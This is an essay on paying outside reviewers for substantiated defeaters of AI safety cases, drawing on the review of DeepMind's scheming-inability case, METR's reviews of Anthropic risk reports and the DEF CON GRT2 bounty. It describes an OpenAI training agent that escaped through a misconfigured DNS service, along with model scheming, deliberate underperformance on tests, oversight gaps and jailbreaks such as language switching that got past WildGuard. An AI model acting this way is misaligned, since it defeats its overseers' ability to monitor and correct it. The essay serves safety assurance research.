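# Paying reviewers for each substantiated defeater of an AI safety argument

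## What is a defeater, and what would a reviewer be paid for?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases in industries where failures can kill people, and AI developers have begun to adopt the idea. A structured argument of this kind about any property, including safety, is called an assurance case. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of an assurance case, such as a test run on the wrong version of the software, an omitted hazard, or a conclusion that does not follow from its premises.

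A developer could pay outside reviewers for each defeater of its safety case that they substantiate, much as software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. As of December 2026, no such scheme appears to be running for any AI safety case, so the rules are still undecided, including what exactly a reviewer would be paid for.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an argument that its makers can defend and that covers deployment only in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives a system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. The scope matters because an argument about a model that only staff can use does not carry over to its public release.

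In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Under the arrangements described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, so a reviewer who could show that it does fall short would be of practical use.

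### A small safety case

Suppose a company lets its programmers use an AI coding agent inside its own network and wants to argue that this is safe. The company and its numbers are fictional. Its safety case might run as follows.

- Top claim: if the agent tries to reach the open internet, the company will stop it before it does serious damage.
- Subclaim A: the monitoring software flags every attempt to reach the internet. The evidence is a test in which engineers planted 500 attempts and the monitor flagged all of them.
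- Subclaim B: security staff halt any flagged session within ten minutes. The evidence is the record of 40 drills, all of them finished inside the limit.

Each claim, piece of evidence and step from one to another is a node in the argument. The step from the two subclaims to the top claim is easy to overlook because nobody wrote it down. It holds only if ten minutes is too short for serious damage.

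### Arguing by elimination

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, instead applies Francis Bacon's principle that a claim deserves confidence only so far as people have identified and removed the reasons it might be false. The method is now called eliminative argumentation. In its notation, an inference from evidence E to a claim C is written "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where R, S and T are the defeaters and the dots are there because nobody ever has the complete list.

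Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, a short paper of 2013, went as far as calling a successful test result meaningless by itself. It begins to count when somebody can name the doubt it removes. (They also proposed counting removed doubts as a measure of confidence.)

A defeater can attack an argument's conclusion, its inference or its evidence. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and Henry Prakken drew attention to undermining defeaters. The 2012 report explains all three with an argument adapted from Stephen Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen. A rebutting defeater shows that the conclusion is false, for example because Harry has renounced his citizenship. An undercutting defeater shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. If both of Harry's parents were foreigners without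 settled status when he was born, his birth in Bermuda doesn't establish that he is a citizen, though he may have become one some other way. An undermining defeater shows that the evidence is wrong, for example because Harry was born in London, though he may well be British.

A rebutting defeater for the coding agent's safety argument could be a log entry recording that the monitor flagged a session late one Saturday and nobody halted it for two hours. Subclaim B would then be false. Something close to this happened on 20 September 2026, according to OpenAI's account as reported by 日本時事新聞. An agent in training got out through a misconfigured DNS service (the directory that turns internet names into addresses) and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran on for two and a half hours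 before OpenAI stopped it.

An undermining defeater would be the discovery that the 500 planted attempts tested last spring's monitor, which the company has since replaced. The results would be genuine, but they would not be about the current monitor. An undercutting defeater would challenge the unwritten step by pointing out that ten minutes is long enough for an agent to copy a password and pass it to somebody outside. The company would then not have established its top claim, even if both subclaims were true and all the evidence was sound. Perhaps no serious damage would follow in practice, but the argument gives no reason to think so.

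Goodenough and colleagues say that a rebutting defeater makes a conclusion necessarily false, while an undercutting one makes it not necessarily true. Reviewers would also need different information to find each kind. They could raise the point about ten minutes just by reading the argument and thinking hard about it, but they would need logs to find the Saturday session and version records to find the replaced monitor. A developer that publishes its argument and keeps its records private would probably receive mostly undercutting defeaters, whatever it offered to pay.

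Another difficulty is that doubting has no natural end. Goodenough and colleagues work through the example of a medical device's keypad, where the claim is that nobody could misread the markings. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity. The review itself could have been poor, but the reviewers had followed accepted practice, and Goodenough and colleagues stopped there because they thought no further doubt would be credible. The other evidence was a set of logs that showed no user errors. The people or the conditions in the trial might have been unusual, and they left both doubts unresolved. Where to stop is a judgement on which people can reasonably disagree, and paying reviewers for defeaters would give them a reason to disagree.

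### What becomes of a doubt

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes what should happen to a defeater after someone raises it. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building assurance cases. Its software tool, Clarissa/ASCE, diagrams the argument and checks it.

A defeater starts as a doubt attached to a suspect node in the argument, and it can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Somebody then has to investigate the doubt and either dismiss it as unwarranted or turn it into a specific counter-claim. If they make a counter-claim, they attach a subcase, which is a small argument that confirms or refutes that claim.

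Take the complaint about the replaced monitor. If the version records confirm it, the defeater is sustained. The company must repair the case, most obviously by running the 500 attempts again, and if the new monitor misses some of them the company must repair the monitor as well. If the records show that only the version number changed, the defeater is refuted and the case stands as it was. Or the monitor did change, but only in the way it formats its reports, and the company states in writing why it can live with the difference. Bloomfield and colleagues call a defeater accepted on those terms a residual risk. "Residual doubt" is a better name, since what remains is a doubt about the argument whose risk somebody has judged tolerable. (Goodenough and colleagues use that phrase more loosely, for any defeater that nobody has eliminated.)

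The developer can keep a record of the defeater in all these cases. A defeater that was refuted or led to a repair stays in the file as commentary for the next person who has the same worry. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to treat a new defeater as a contribution to the safety case rather than a criticism of it.

They mainly have in mind the people who build the case. By the time evaluators receive it, the developer should have refuted or openly accepted every recorded doubt. Whether evaluators should then raise defeaters of their own is contentious, and the three quote a colleague, Shankar, for the view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". A scheme that pays outsiders for defeaters favors debate. It also begins after the developer has declared the argument finished, so each sustained defeater would slightly embarrass the developer as well as cost money.

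### How one doubt reaches the top claim

Bloomfield and colleagues classify each claim as true, false or unsupported. The example of the replaced monitor can illustrate their short rules for passing these values up the argument.

1. The reviewer attaches the defeater to the evidence from the 500 planted attempts. Evidence is not a claim, so the rules treat the claim directly above it as the affected one: "the monitor flagged all 500 planted attempts".
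2. Nobody has investigated yet. A defeater without a subcase is itself unsupported, and an unsupported defeater makes the affected claim unsupported. This overrides whatever else speaks in the claim's favour.
3. Subclaim A rests on that claim. A parent claim is true only when everything beneath it is true, so subclaim A becomes unsupported.
4. The top claim rests on A and B together. B is still true, which is not enough, and the top claim becomes unsupported too.

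If an investigation refutes the defeater, its value becomes false and every claim above it returns to its previous value. A residual doubt is also marked false, so accepting a doubt has the same effect in the diagram as disproving it. Readers can tell which happened only from the written justification.

If the investigation sustains the defeater, the affected claim stays unsupported, but it is not treated as false. The reviewer has shown only that nobody tested the new monitor, which may still be excellent. Inferring that a conclusion is false because a premise failed is the fallacy of denying the antecedent, and the rules do not allow that inference at any level of the argument.

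This makes it hard to pay by results, because an idle question and a proven flaw affect the top claim in the same way. So do a small flaw and a large one, since a single unsupported node anywhere beneath the top claim is enough to unsettle it. To tell a question from a finding, somebody has to check the status of the defeater itself. The tool also assumes that a defeater, if true, counts against the node it points to, and Bloomfield and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether it does. A reviewer could attach a true but irrelevant statement, and it would still count against the claim in the diagram.

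### Answering a defeater with another

All the defeaters raised so far against the coding agent are exploratory. They are comments on the argument from outside, and they need only cast doubt on the node they point to, not contradict it. An exact defeater is the precise negation of the claim it targets, and it is a step within the argument. For example, to show that a newly installed electric light is in order, one can attach the exact defeater "the light is faulty" and then refute every way in which it could be faulty. If the defeater is false, the claim is true, and vice versa. If the defeater remains unsupported, so does the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues generally prefer positive arguments, but they use exact defeaters to fit eliminative argumentation into their method.

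A defeater can also target another defeater. In the electric light example, an electrician argues that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. An exploratory defeater is that checking these three is not sufficient, since any of them might work today and fail next month. The electrician replies that the bulb is an LED and will last for years. This reply is a second-level defeater, and it refutes one part of the objection, the claim that the bulb will soon wear out. But nobody has addressed whether the switch or the wiring will fail, so those parts of the objection remain unsupported, and so do the objection as a whole and the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that future failure is a valid concern and that the electrician should extend the case to cover it.

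A developer that contests a paid finding would be making second-level defeaters, and partly successful replies like the electrician's are likely to be common. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn against replies that merely contradict the reviewer, which leave the dispute where it started. In the coding agent's case, "ten minutes is perfectly safe" would be such a reply. A proper reply would be "No password the agent can read works from outside the network", which a reviewer could check.

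### What QNX found

The best evidence that this method finds real faults comes from BlackBerry QNX, which sells an operating system certified for use in road vehicles. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that the company prepared assurance cases for the product in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016. Professionals wrote each case in two notations, and every case satisfied the auditors. For the product's 2018 certification, the company switched to eliminative argumentation and asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe.

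They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed, some procedural and some technical. The company fixed the trivial ones at once. Others needed slower changes to its processes, so it filed thirteen concession requests with the certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it falls short of a particular paragraph of the standard, sets out a plan to fix this and promises regular updates.

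Hobbs gives three examples. In the first, QNX programmers had to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submitted a change for review. When asked in earlier years whether they did this, they said yes, and an audit of some random reviews supported their answer. In 2018 they were asked whether they could think of any occasion when it had not happened. Some recalled that when a reviewer sent code back for revision, the programmers did not always publish fresh results with the new version. This had bothered them for some time, but it was too minor to report. In the second example, the document that tells customers about bugs that might affect safety did not always go out on schedule. In the third, engineers tested the core of the operating system by deliberately injecting faults, but these turned out not to be truly representative of the random errors that occur in the field,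 and the company set about making them more realistic.

This is a short report by one company about its own product, with no comparison group. A seventh review by any method might have found something, and Hobbs does not say how serious the technical problems were. He concedes that ordinary audits could have caught all three of his examples. But six audits had missed them, and more than twenty problems is a lot to attribute to a fresh look alone.

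It is less clear how far the result carries over to paid outsiders. The code-check problem came from programmers' memories, and an outsider working from the documents would have had little chance of finding it. But anyone who knows the field could have raised the fault-injection problem by asking whether injected faults resemble real ones. Hobbs adds that the engineers raised many possible problems and eliminated most of them, but he does not say how many. Anyone setting a price would want to know the ratio of doubts to real problems.

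### What the reviewer sells

A scheme could pay reviewers for each doubt raised, each defeater sustained or each change made to the case. Nobody has tried any of these options on an AI safety case.

A developer could pay reviewers for each doubt they raise. Payment would be quick and need little judging, and it would reward the sort of broad suspicion that served QNX well. But doubts take almost no effort to write, and a reviewer can always raise another. After asking about the replaced monitor, the coding agent's reviewer can ask whether the drills were too easy, whether the staff knew they were coming, and whether anyone checked the clock. Each question leaves the top claim unsupported until someone at the company has dealt with it, so the developer would pay twice, first for the question and then for the investigation. The people raising doubts at QNX were the company's own engineers,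 who had to live with the answers and so had a reason for restraint that outside reviewers paid per doubt would lack.

If the unit is the sustained defeater, the reviewer is paid for showing that something is wrong. The reviewer now bears the risk that an investigation will go unpaid, and will drop weak ideas before submitting them. Refuted doubts earn nothing, even though raising a doubt and properly answering it strengthens the case. Reviewers would also favour whatever they can prove with the access they have. The Saturday log entry is easy to prove for anyone who can see it. The point about ten minutes could be the most important of the three defeaters, but it is the hardest to settle, since the reviewer may have to build a working attack to show that ten minutes is long enough.

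Paying for each change to the case sounds closest to what the public would want, because the reviewer is then paid for an improvement, but the developer decides whether to change anything. It can agree that ten minutes is too long, accept the gap as a residual doubt, leave the rest of the argument alone and owe the reviewer nothing. It can also change the case without making anyone safer, for example by rewriting its top claim to promise only that it will "usually" stop the agent in time. A reviewer paid on completion would also have had to wait for QNX's slower repairs, which went into plans with regular updates.

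The sustained defeater seems to be the best of these units to pay for, because it is something the reviewer controls and the developer can use. The scheme should also pay a small fee for a refuted doubt that took real work to answer, so that reviewers don't keep to the safest findings. In the method of Bloomfield and colleagues, a defeater becomes sustained when an investigation confirms it, but the developer would run most of those investigations and could let them drag on. Payment should therefore depend on whether the reviewer has substantiated the defeater, meaning that it meets a standard of proof that the scheme fixes in advance and someone other than the developer applies. That standard can be lower than the one for accepting the safety case. For example, a reviewer who produces the version records for the monitor should be paid even if the company never repeats the test.

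## What do outside reviews of AI safety cases find?

Outside reviewers have already looked for faults in several AI safety arguments, though nobody appears to have paid them per defeater. The most useful example for anyone considering such payments is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., April 2026), which lists twenty defeaters of an argument from Google DeepMind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed a series of Anthropic's risk reports and has more than once accepted a report's conclusion while finding the argument for it inadequate.

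### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind published its safety case in May 2025, in a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The case addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Proving that a model has no such goals is hard, so DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of doing severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals were.

The argument has two branches. According to the first, a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and the other is basic situational awareness, meaning that the model knows enough about itself and its surroundings to make use of the knowledge. According to the second branch, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. With H for severe harm, S for the stealth and A for the awareness, it runs:

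1. H only if both S and A.
2. Not S, or not A.
3. Therefore not H.

The logic is valid, so a critic has to attack a premise or show that "not H" is not quite equivalent to the top claim. DeepMind supported the first premise largely by an analogy with employees. It argued that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be just as good at hiding to cause such harm. It supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and the model did poorly on most of them.

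### Six people for a day a week

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months on this argument, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped create. Some of the team had not worked on safety cases before. The authors belong to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. They name no funder.

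The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then examined its scope and purpose, checked each step for validity, drew a model of the system and brainstormed ways it could cause harm. Some assessed the test results while others looked up the literature DeepMind cited. Finally, they wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the safety case.

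The reviewers later found that surprisingly many of the points they developed over the following weeks were already in at least one person's notes from that first reading. Those with more experience of AI and safety assurance had noticed more of them. The reviewers never developed a few of their early doubts, including the worry that DeepMind treated scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, when it might have it in part. They suggest that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before continuing the review.

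The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. Some of their criticisms depend on that choice. For example, a missing hazard log (a record of what could go wrong, why, and how badly) is a serious gap in a safety case used to justify deployment but a minor one in a research paper. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument, and some of its own doubts, more explicitly than most developers do.

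### The twenty defeaters

Two members of the team compiled the list. Each looked for defeaters at every node in one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work. Each defeater's label shows its target, so D1.2.1.1-2 is the second defeater on claim 1.2.1.1. The reviewers marked ten of the twenty defeaters as points DeepMind had already noted.

One of those ten repeats another. D1.2.1.2-1 is the concern that a model may do poorly on the stealth tests only because the testers failed to draw out its abilities or because it underperformed on purpose. D1.2.2.2-1 is the same concern about the awareness tests, and the reviewers describe it as the same underlying issue.

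Ten is also a generous count of the new defeaters. One objects that DeepMind set the pass mark for situational awareness arbitrarily, but elsewhere in their paper the reviewers quote "somewhat arbitrary" thresholds as a weakness that DeepMind had acknowledged. Three others depend on the possibility that a model's surroundings will supply what the model lacks. A strict reader could drop the first objection and merge these three, leaving seven.

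The known defeaters were serious. For example, DeepMind had conceded that AI agents might work too fast for human overseers, and that a developer might have economic reasons to watch them less closely than it watches its staff. The reviewers found that DeepMind had called these doubts important but still expected its case to hold for the near future, without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, DeepMind had recorded the doubts but had neither refuted them nor justified accepting them.

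Five of the new entries show the range of the list.

**The top claim is too wide (D1-1).** The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument underneath deals only with harm through scheming, in an internal deployment that the paper describes loosely. It does not address harm that a misaligned model does openly, which the claim also covers. The reviewers recommend narrowing the claim or extending the argument to match it. The reviewers understood DeepMind to have chosen the wide wording on purpose, in the belief that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

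The reviewers also had to decide what "severe harm" meant, because DeepMind had set no threshold and had written in another paper that society should decide. They defined it as a single incident causing more than a billion dollars in losses, more than a hundred deaths, or thousands of casualties. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, sees a general problem. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than test claims in a structured safety case. D1-1 partly supports her view, although showing a developer exactly where its claim is imprecise is also useful.

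**One ability may be enough (D1.1-1).** A model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because the relevant information might be in the text it is given to work on. In a companion entry, D1.1-2, the reviewers make the converse point about a model with awareness but no stealth. If both are right, the first premise weakens to "H only if S or A", and DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both abilities, as the reviewers recommend, rather than just one. That is much harder, because a weakness in either set of tests would then undermine the argument.

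**Oversight is assumed without evidence (D1.1.1.2-1).** This entry challenges the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph of analogy. They asked for operational evidence of how well human reviewers and monitoring software perform, and for evidence that the layers of oversight do not all fail together.

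The reviewers also argued, less convincingly, that the claim is false, citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, at an estimated cost of two billion dollars or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code and lost more than 460 million dollars after 45 minutes of unintended orders. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. The damage from CrowdStrike's update is well above it, but nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to do damage, so DeepMind could reply that its claim was about sabotage. The claim as worded also covers accidents, so the example does count against it. The complaint about missing evidence stands regardless of the CrowdStrike example, and would be much easier to substantiate than the argument that the claim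 is false.

**The tests covered only part of the system (D1.2.1.1-2).** DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, whereas staff would use it with tools, monitors and other software around it. A model that fails at a task by itself may not fail in that setting. The reviewers propose testing the whole deployed agent or limiting the claim to what DeepMind tested. DeepMind had already conceded that its stealth tests might not generalise to sabotage of code or research, so this entry adds a new reason for an existing doubt.

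**The awareness tests are nearly all alike (D1.2.2.1-2).** Nine of the eleven check whether the model notices that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers estimate that only about three of the tests are distinct. They add that most of the tests cover a single session, so they miss any awareness that builds up over several. DeepMind had noted that these tests might be too hard or too specific, but the reviewers' count of nine near-copies is more precise, and a third party could check it in an afternoon.

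The reviewers also made mistakes. In an appendix, they object that DeepMind requires situational awareness at "top-human level", but the safety case requires only basic awareness, as they correctly report elsewhere. They also print no reply from DeepMind. The twenty defeaters are therefore claims by capable people that no third party has upheld or refuted.

### What else the reviewers produced

Besides a list of defeaters, the reviewers' four months of work produced a diagram of the system, which they drew because DeepMind had not specified the system it was arguing was safe. The diagram has eleven components, including the people who set tasks, the people who approve results, and the agent's memory, tools and monitors. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model at the core. The diagram makes defeater D1.2.1.1-2 much easier to see.

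The reviewers also identified four risk pathways to severe harm. In the first two, a present-day model weakens the company's defences and a later model does the damage. The weakening may be deliberate, or it may happen because staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems. In the third, a misaligned model causes harm directly. The fourth begins with an employee's mistake, such as running an agent in a test environment that is less isolated than staff believe. Five months after the review, an OpenAI agent got out through a roughly similar gap, a misconfigured DNS service. The reviewers judged that stealth and situational awareness might help a model cause harm by the fourth pathway but were not necessary. If they are right, even proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both would not establish the top claim as DeepMind worded it, and D1-1 becomes the most damaging entry on the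 list.

The three counter-cases combine many of these points. In the first, the reviewers argue that DeepMind's tests don't adequately support the conclusions drawn from them. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim. The reviewers rated the test evidence as weak confirmation that the model lacked either ability in deployment, but as moderate confirmation of narrower claims about the tests themselves. They also argue that no known method can demonstrate very high reliability by testing a system only from the outside. That may well be right, but it would apply equally to any other developer that relied on such tests, so it is more a position on the whole field than a finding about Gemini.

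The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind never specified who would review what, how quickly reviewers could step in or who could shut the system down, and people who supervise machines get tired and come to trust them too much. The third is that testing a product is not enough without assurance about the organisation behind it, for example that it controls changes to the model after testing and that somebody has authority to stop a deployment.

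### When the argument fails and the conclusion stands

The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm by scheming. Barrett and colleagues say their counter-cases aim to show only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion in the strong form it chose, not that such harm will occur. A conclusion can be true even if every published argument for it is bad, so defeating an argument does not show that its conclusion is false.

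METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best example. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found significant faults in the argument. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about use of the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. But by May it agreed, because its own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one.

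An October review of a larger question had the same result. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the less pervasive kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

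METR relied mostly on limited capability, which is close to the first of Anthropic's eight claims. Anthropic's argument can rest mostly on one claim because it describes several barriers to catastrophe. Roughly, a model would have to be misaligned, able to hide it and able to get past the safeguards, so one solid barrier is enough to keep the risk low. DeepMind's argument is less robust because it needs both of its premises.

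Such defeaters still matter, because limited capability becomes a weaker reason to think models are safe as developers make them more capable. Barrett and colleagues made this point about DeepMind, which intended its case to cover immediate successors of the tested models for four months while it worked to give its models more of the abilities that the case says they lack. A different METR review, published in November, suggests that capability can grow quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a developer will need its arguments about safeguards and alignment to be sound, and it would be better to find their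 faults before then.

Other people may also want to reuse an argument. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for its robots. They developed the company's safety case from DeepMind's, but withdrew the inherited justification about oversight, which defeater D1.1.1.2-1 had challenged.

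A scheme that paid reviewers only for showing that a conclusion was false would have paid nothing for any of the METR work described here, and probably very little for the review of DeepMind. But paying for defeated arguments rewards trivial findings as well as important ones. The miscounted survey answer, for example, is a real and easily proved fault, but it is unlikely to have changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

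### What the reviewers could see, and on whose terms

METR's reviewers had more to go on than DeepMind's. For its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR (2026) had an unredacted copy and answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the risk report. Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Paying reviewers who had only the published report could not have uncovered this defeater.

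In return, Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. The terms have since become more favourable to evaluators. In the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic has also begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

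According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Payment per defeater could conflict with that rule if the developer pays. An occasional fee would create little dependence, but a reviewer who earned a living by finding defeaters in one company's safety arguments would have reason to stay on good terms with that company.

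## Has anyone been paid for showing that an AI safety document is wrong?

In August 2024, the organisers of Generative Red Team 2, a contest at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas, paid people for showing that a language model fell short of its documentation. This appears to be the closest anyone has come to paying for defeaters. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues report in *To Err is AI* (2024) that 495 participants prepared 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 from a pool of $10,000. Some of the paper's authors judged the reports, so this account is largely the organisers' own.

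Participants challenged a model card, a document that describes a model's intended use, test results and limitations for its users. A model card makes claims and cites some evidence, but unlike a safety case, it rarely explains why the evidence is enough.

### Paying for a change to the model card

The model was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a second model called WildGuard had the job of catching harmful requests and answers. Staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, formed a "vendor panel", which played the part of a company deciding whether each reported flaw called for a repair or a disclosure. The payment rule, in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, was "Model documentation changes -> Bounty paid". (AI Village is the volunteer group that hosted the contest.)

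Nobody can show that a system violates its documentation unless the documentation makes definite claims, so the organisers used a new model card. It presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and WildGuard as a barrier to harmful uses. McGregor and colleagues call the card's claims intentionally lofty and unachievable. The panel also deliberately left out a lot of detail so that participants could find omissions as well as errors.

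AI Village's *Rubric* set out how judges would grade participants' reports. The "significance" criterion was whether a report described a violation of the model card that warranted changing the card or the model. The "consistency" criterion was whether a published test already covered the behaviour and, if so, whether the report agreed with its result. The "evidence" criterion was whether the participant had collected the data soundly and whether the statistics supported the claim. The best result was a violation in an area no published test covered, supported by adequate evidence. AI Village described the rubric as a crude version of CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use to rate software flaws. The rubric had no scale for how much harm a flaw could do.

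The consistency rule raised the standard of proof for anyone who contradicted a published test. A participant who said that OLMo readily wrote malware, when a test on the card had found that it didn't, could expect the judges to look harder at the data. It was easier to find a kind of cybercrime that the test had left out than to contradict its result. The rule makes statistical sense, because a new result has to outweigh the old one. But the developer's tests are often the part of a safety case that most needs challenging, and a rule like this would make that somewhat harder.

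### Why one bad answer was not enough

Some of the card's claims were percentages. One participant, writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a claim that a model will refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single bad answer doesn't disprove this claim, because the model could answer one such question in twenty and still meet the 95% threshold.

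Suppose a participant picks 20 toxic questions at random and the model's true refusal rate is exactly 95%. The chance that it answers at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance that it answers five or more is about 0.3%, so five bad answers would be good evidence against the card. But this calculation doesn't apply if the participant tried 200 questions and reported the worst 20. The contest's software recorded every prompt and answer, which let the judges check for such selection. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

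Most participants were used to ordinary software security, where one working attack proves the point, and they sent in single examples. The panel changed the rules after half a day of judging, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. The award for showing that the card needed changing rose tenfold, to $500, and the panel added a $50 award for finding one prompt that made the model violate the card. The tenfold rise implies that the first award was originally $50, so a single violation now earned as much as a proven flaw had earned before the change.

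The panel reviewed all the reports again and paid more than twenty bounties. Most were for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, typically by disguising what the user wants. People could produce these in large numbers, and paying $50 each for 200 would have used up the pool, so the panel barred jailbreaks from the $50 tier for the second day. Jailbreaks could still earn $500, but only as part of a demonstration that something in the card had to change.

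So in less than a day, a small payment for individual examples attracted more of them than the panel wanted to buy. Reports have become easier to write since 2024. In July 2026 GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports, as Hale reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). A scheme that paid for doubts about a safety case would probably have the same problem, because a language model can write a plausible doubt about any node in seconds.

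### The security engineer and the policy researcher

McGregor and colleagues follow two participants through the contest. The first, a security engineer, began with single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The $50 tier helped him, but he was frustrated again when jailbreaks were excluded. After several conversations with the judges, he worked out how to show that whole classes of request got past WildGuard. He won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the greatest body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid out.

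The judges believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that a scheme focus on finding systematic flaws but keep a limited reward for single examples. This is one man's case, interpreted by the people who paid him, but it suggests that small payments can teach newcomers what a good report looks like.

The second participant, a policy researcher, wrote the CSET account. He also started with a jailbreak, which got past WildGuard by switching between languages. The judges advised him to add some statistics, and he earned a bounty after doing so. On the second day the new rules confused him, so he asked an organiser and concluded that he should be attacking the model card rather than the model.

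The card described a broad ability to give advice but did not mention legal advice. He remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble for using ChatGPT for research, so he first tried to get OLMo to agree with common legal fallacies. That worked, but he had to read every answer closely to see whether it was wrong. He then asked about laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" in food trucks, and OLMo summarised them. Any summary of a nonexistent bill had to be made up, so these answers were much easier to grade.

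He submitted eight such prompts with statistics on how often each succeeded. The judges replied that the report had great potential but needed 20 prompts, so he wrote twelve more. The panel updated the card with a warning about professional advice, and he won the grand prize for the best single submission.

Other documentation for OLMo, which the participants did not have, already ruled out legal advice, so the problem was in a sense already known. Paying for it was still fair, since someone reading only the card could not have known that. Only the card changed, with the addition of a warning. McGregor and colleagues say the warning makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who filed invented case law in court. That seems optimistic, since the warning can help only people who read it.

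### How much of this applies to safety cases

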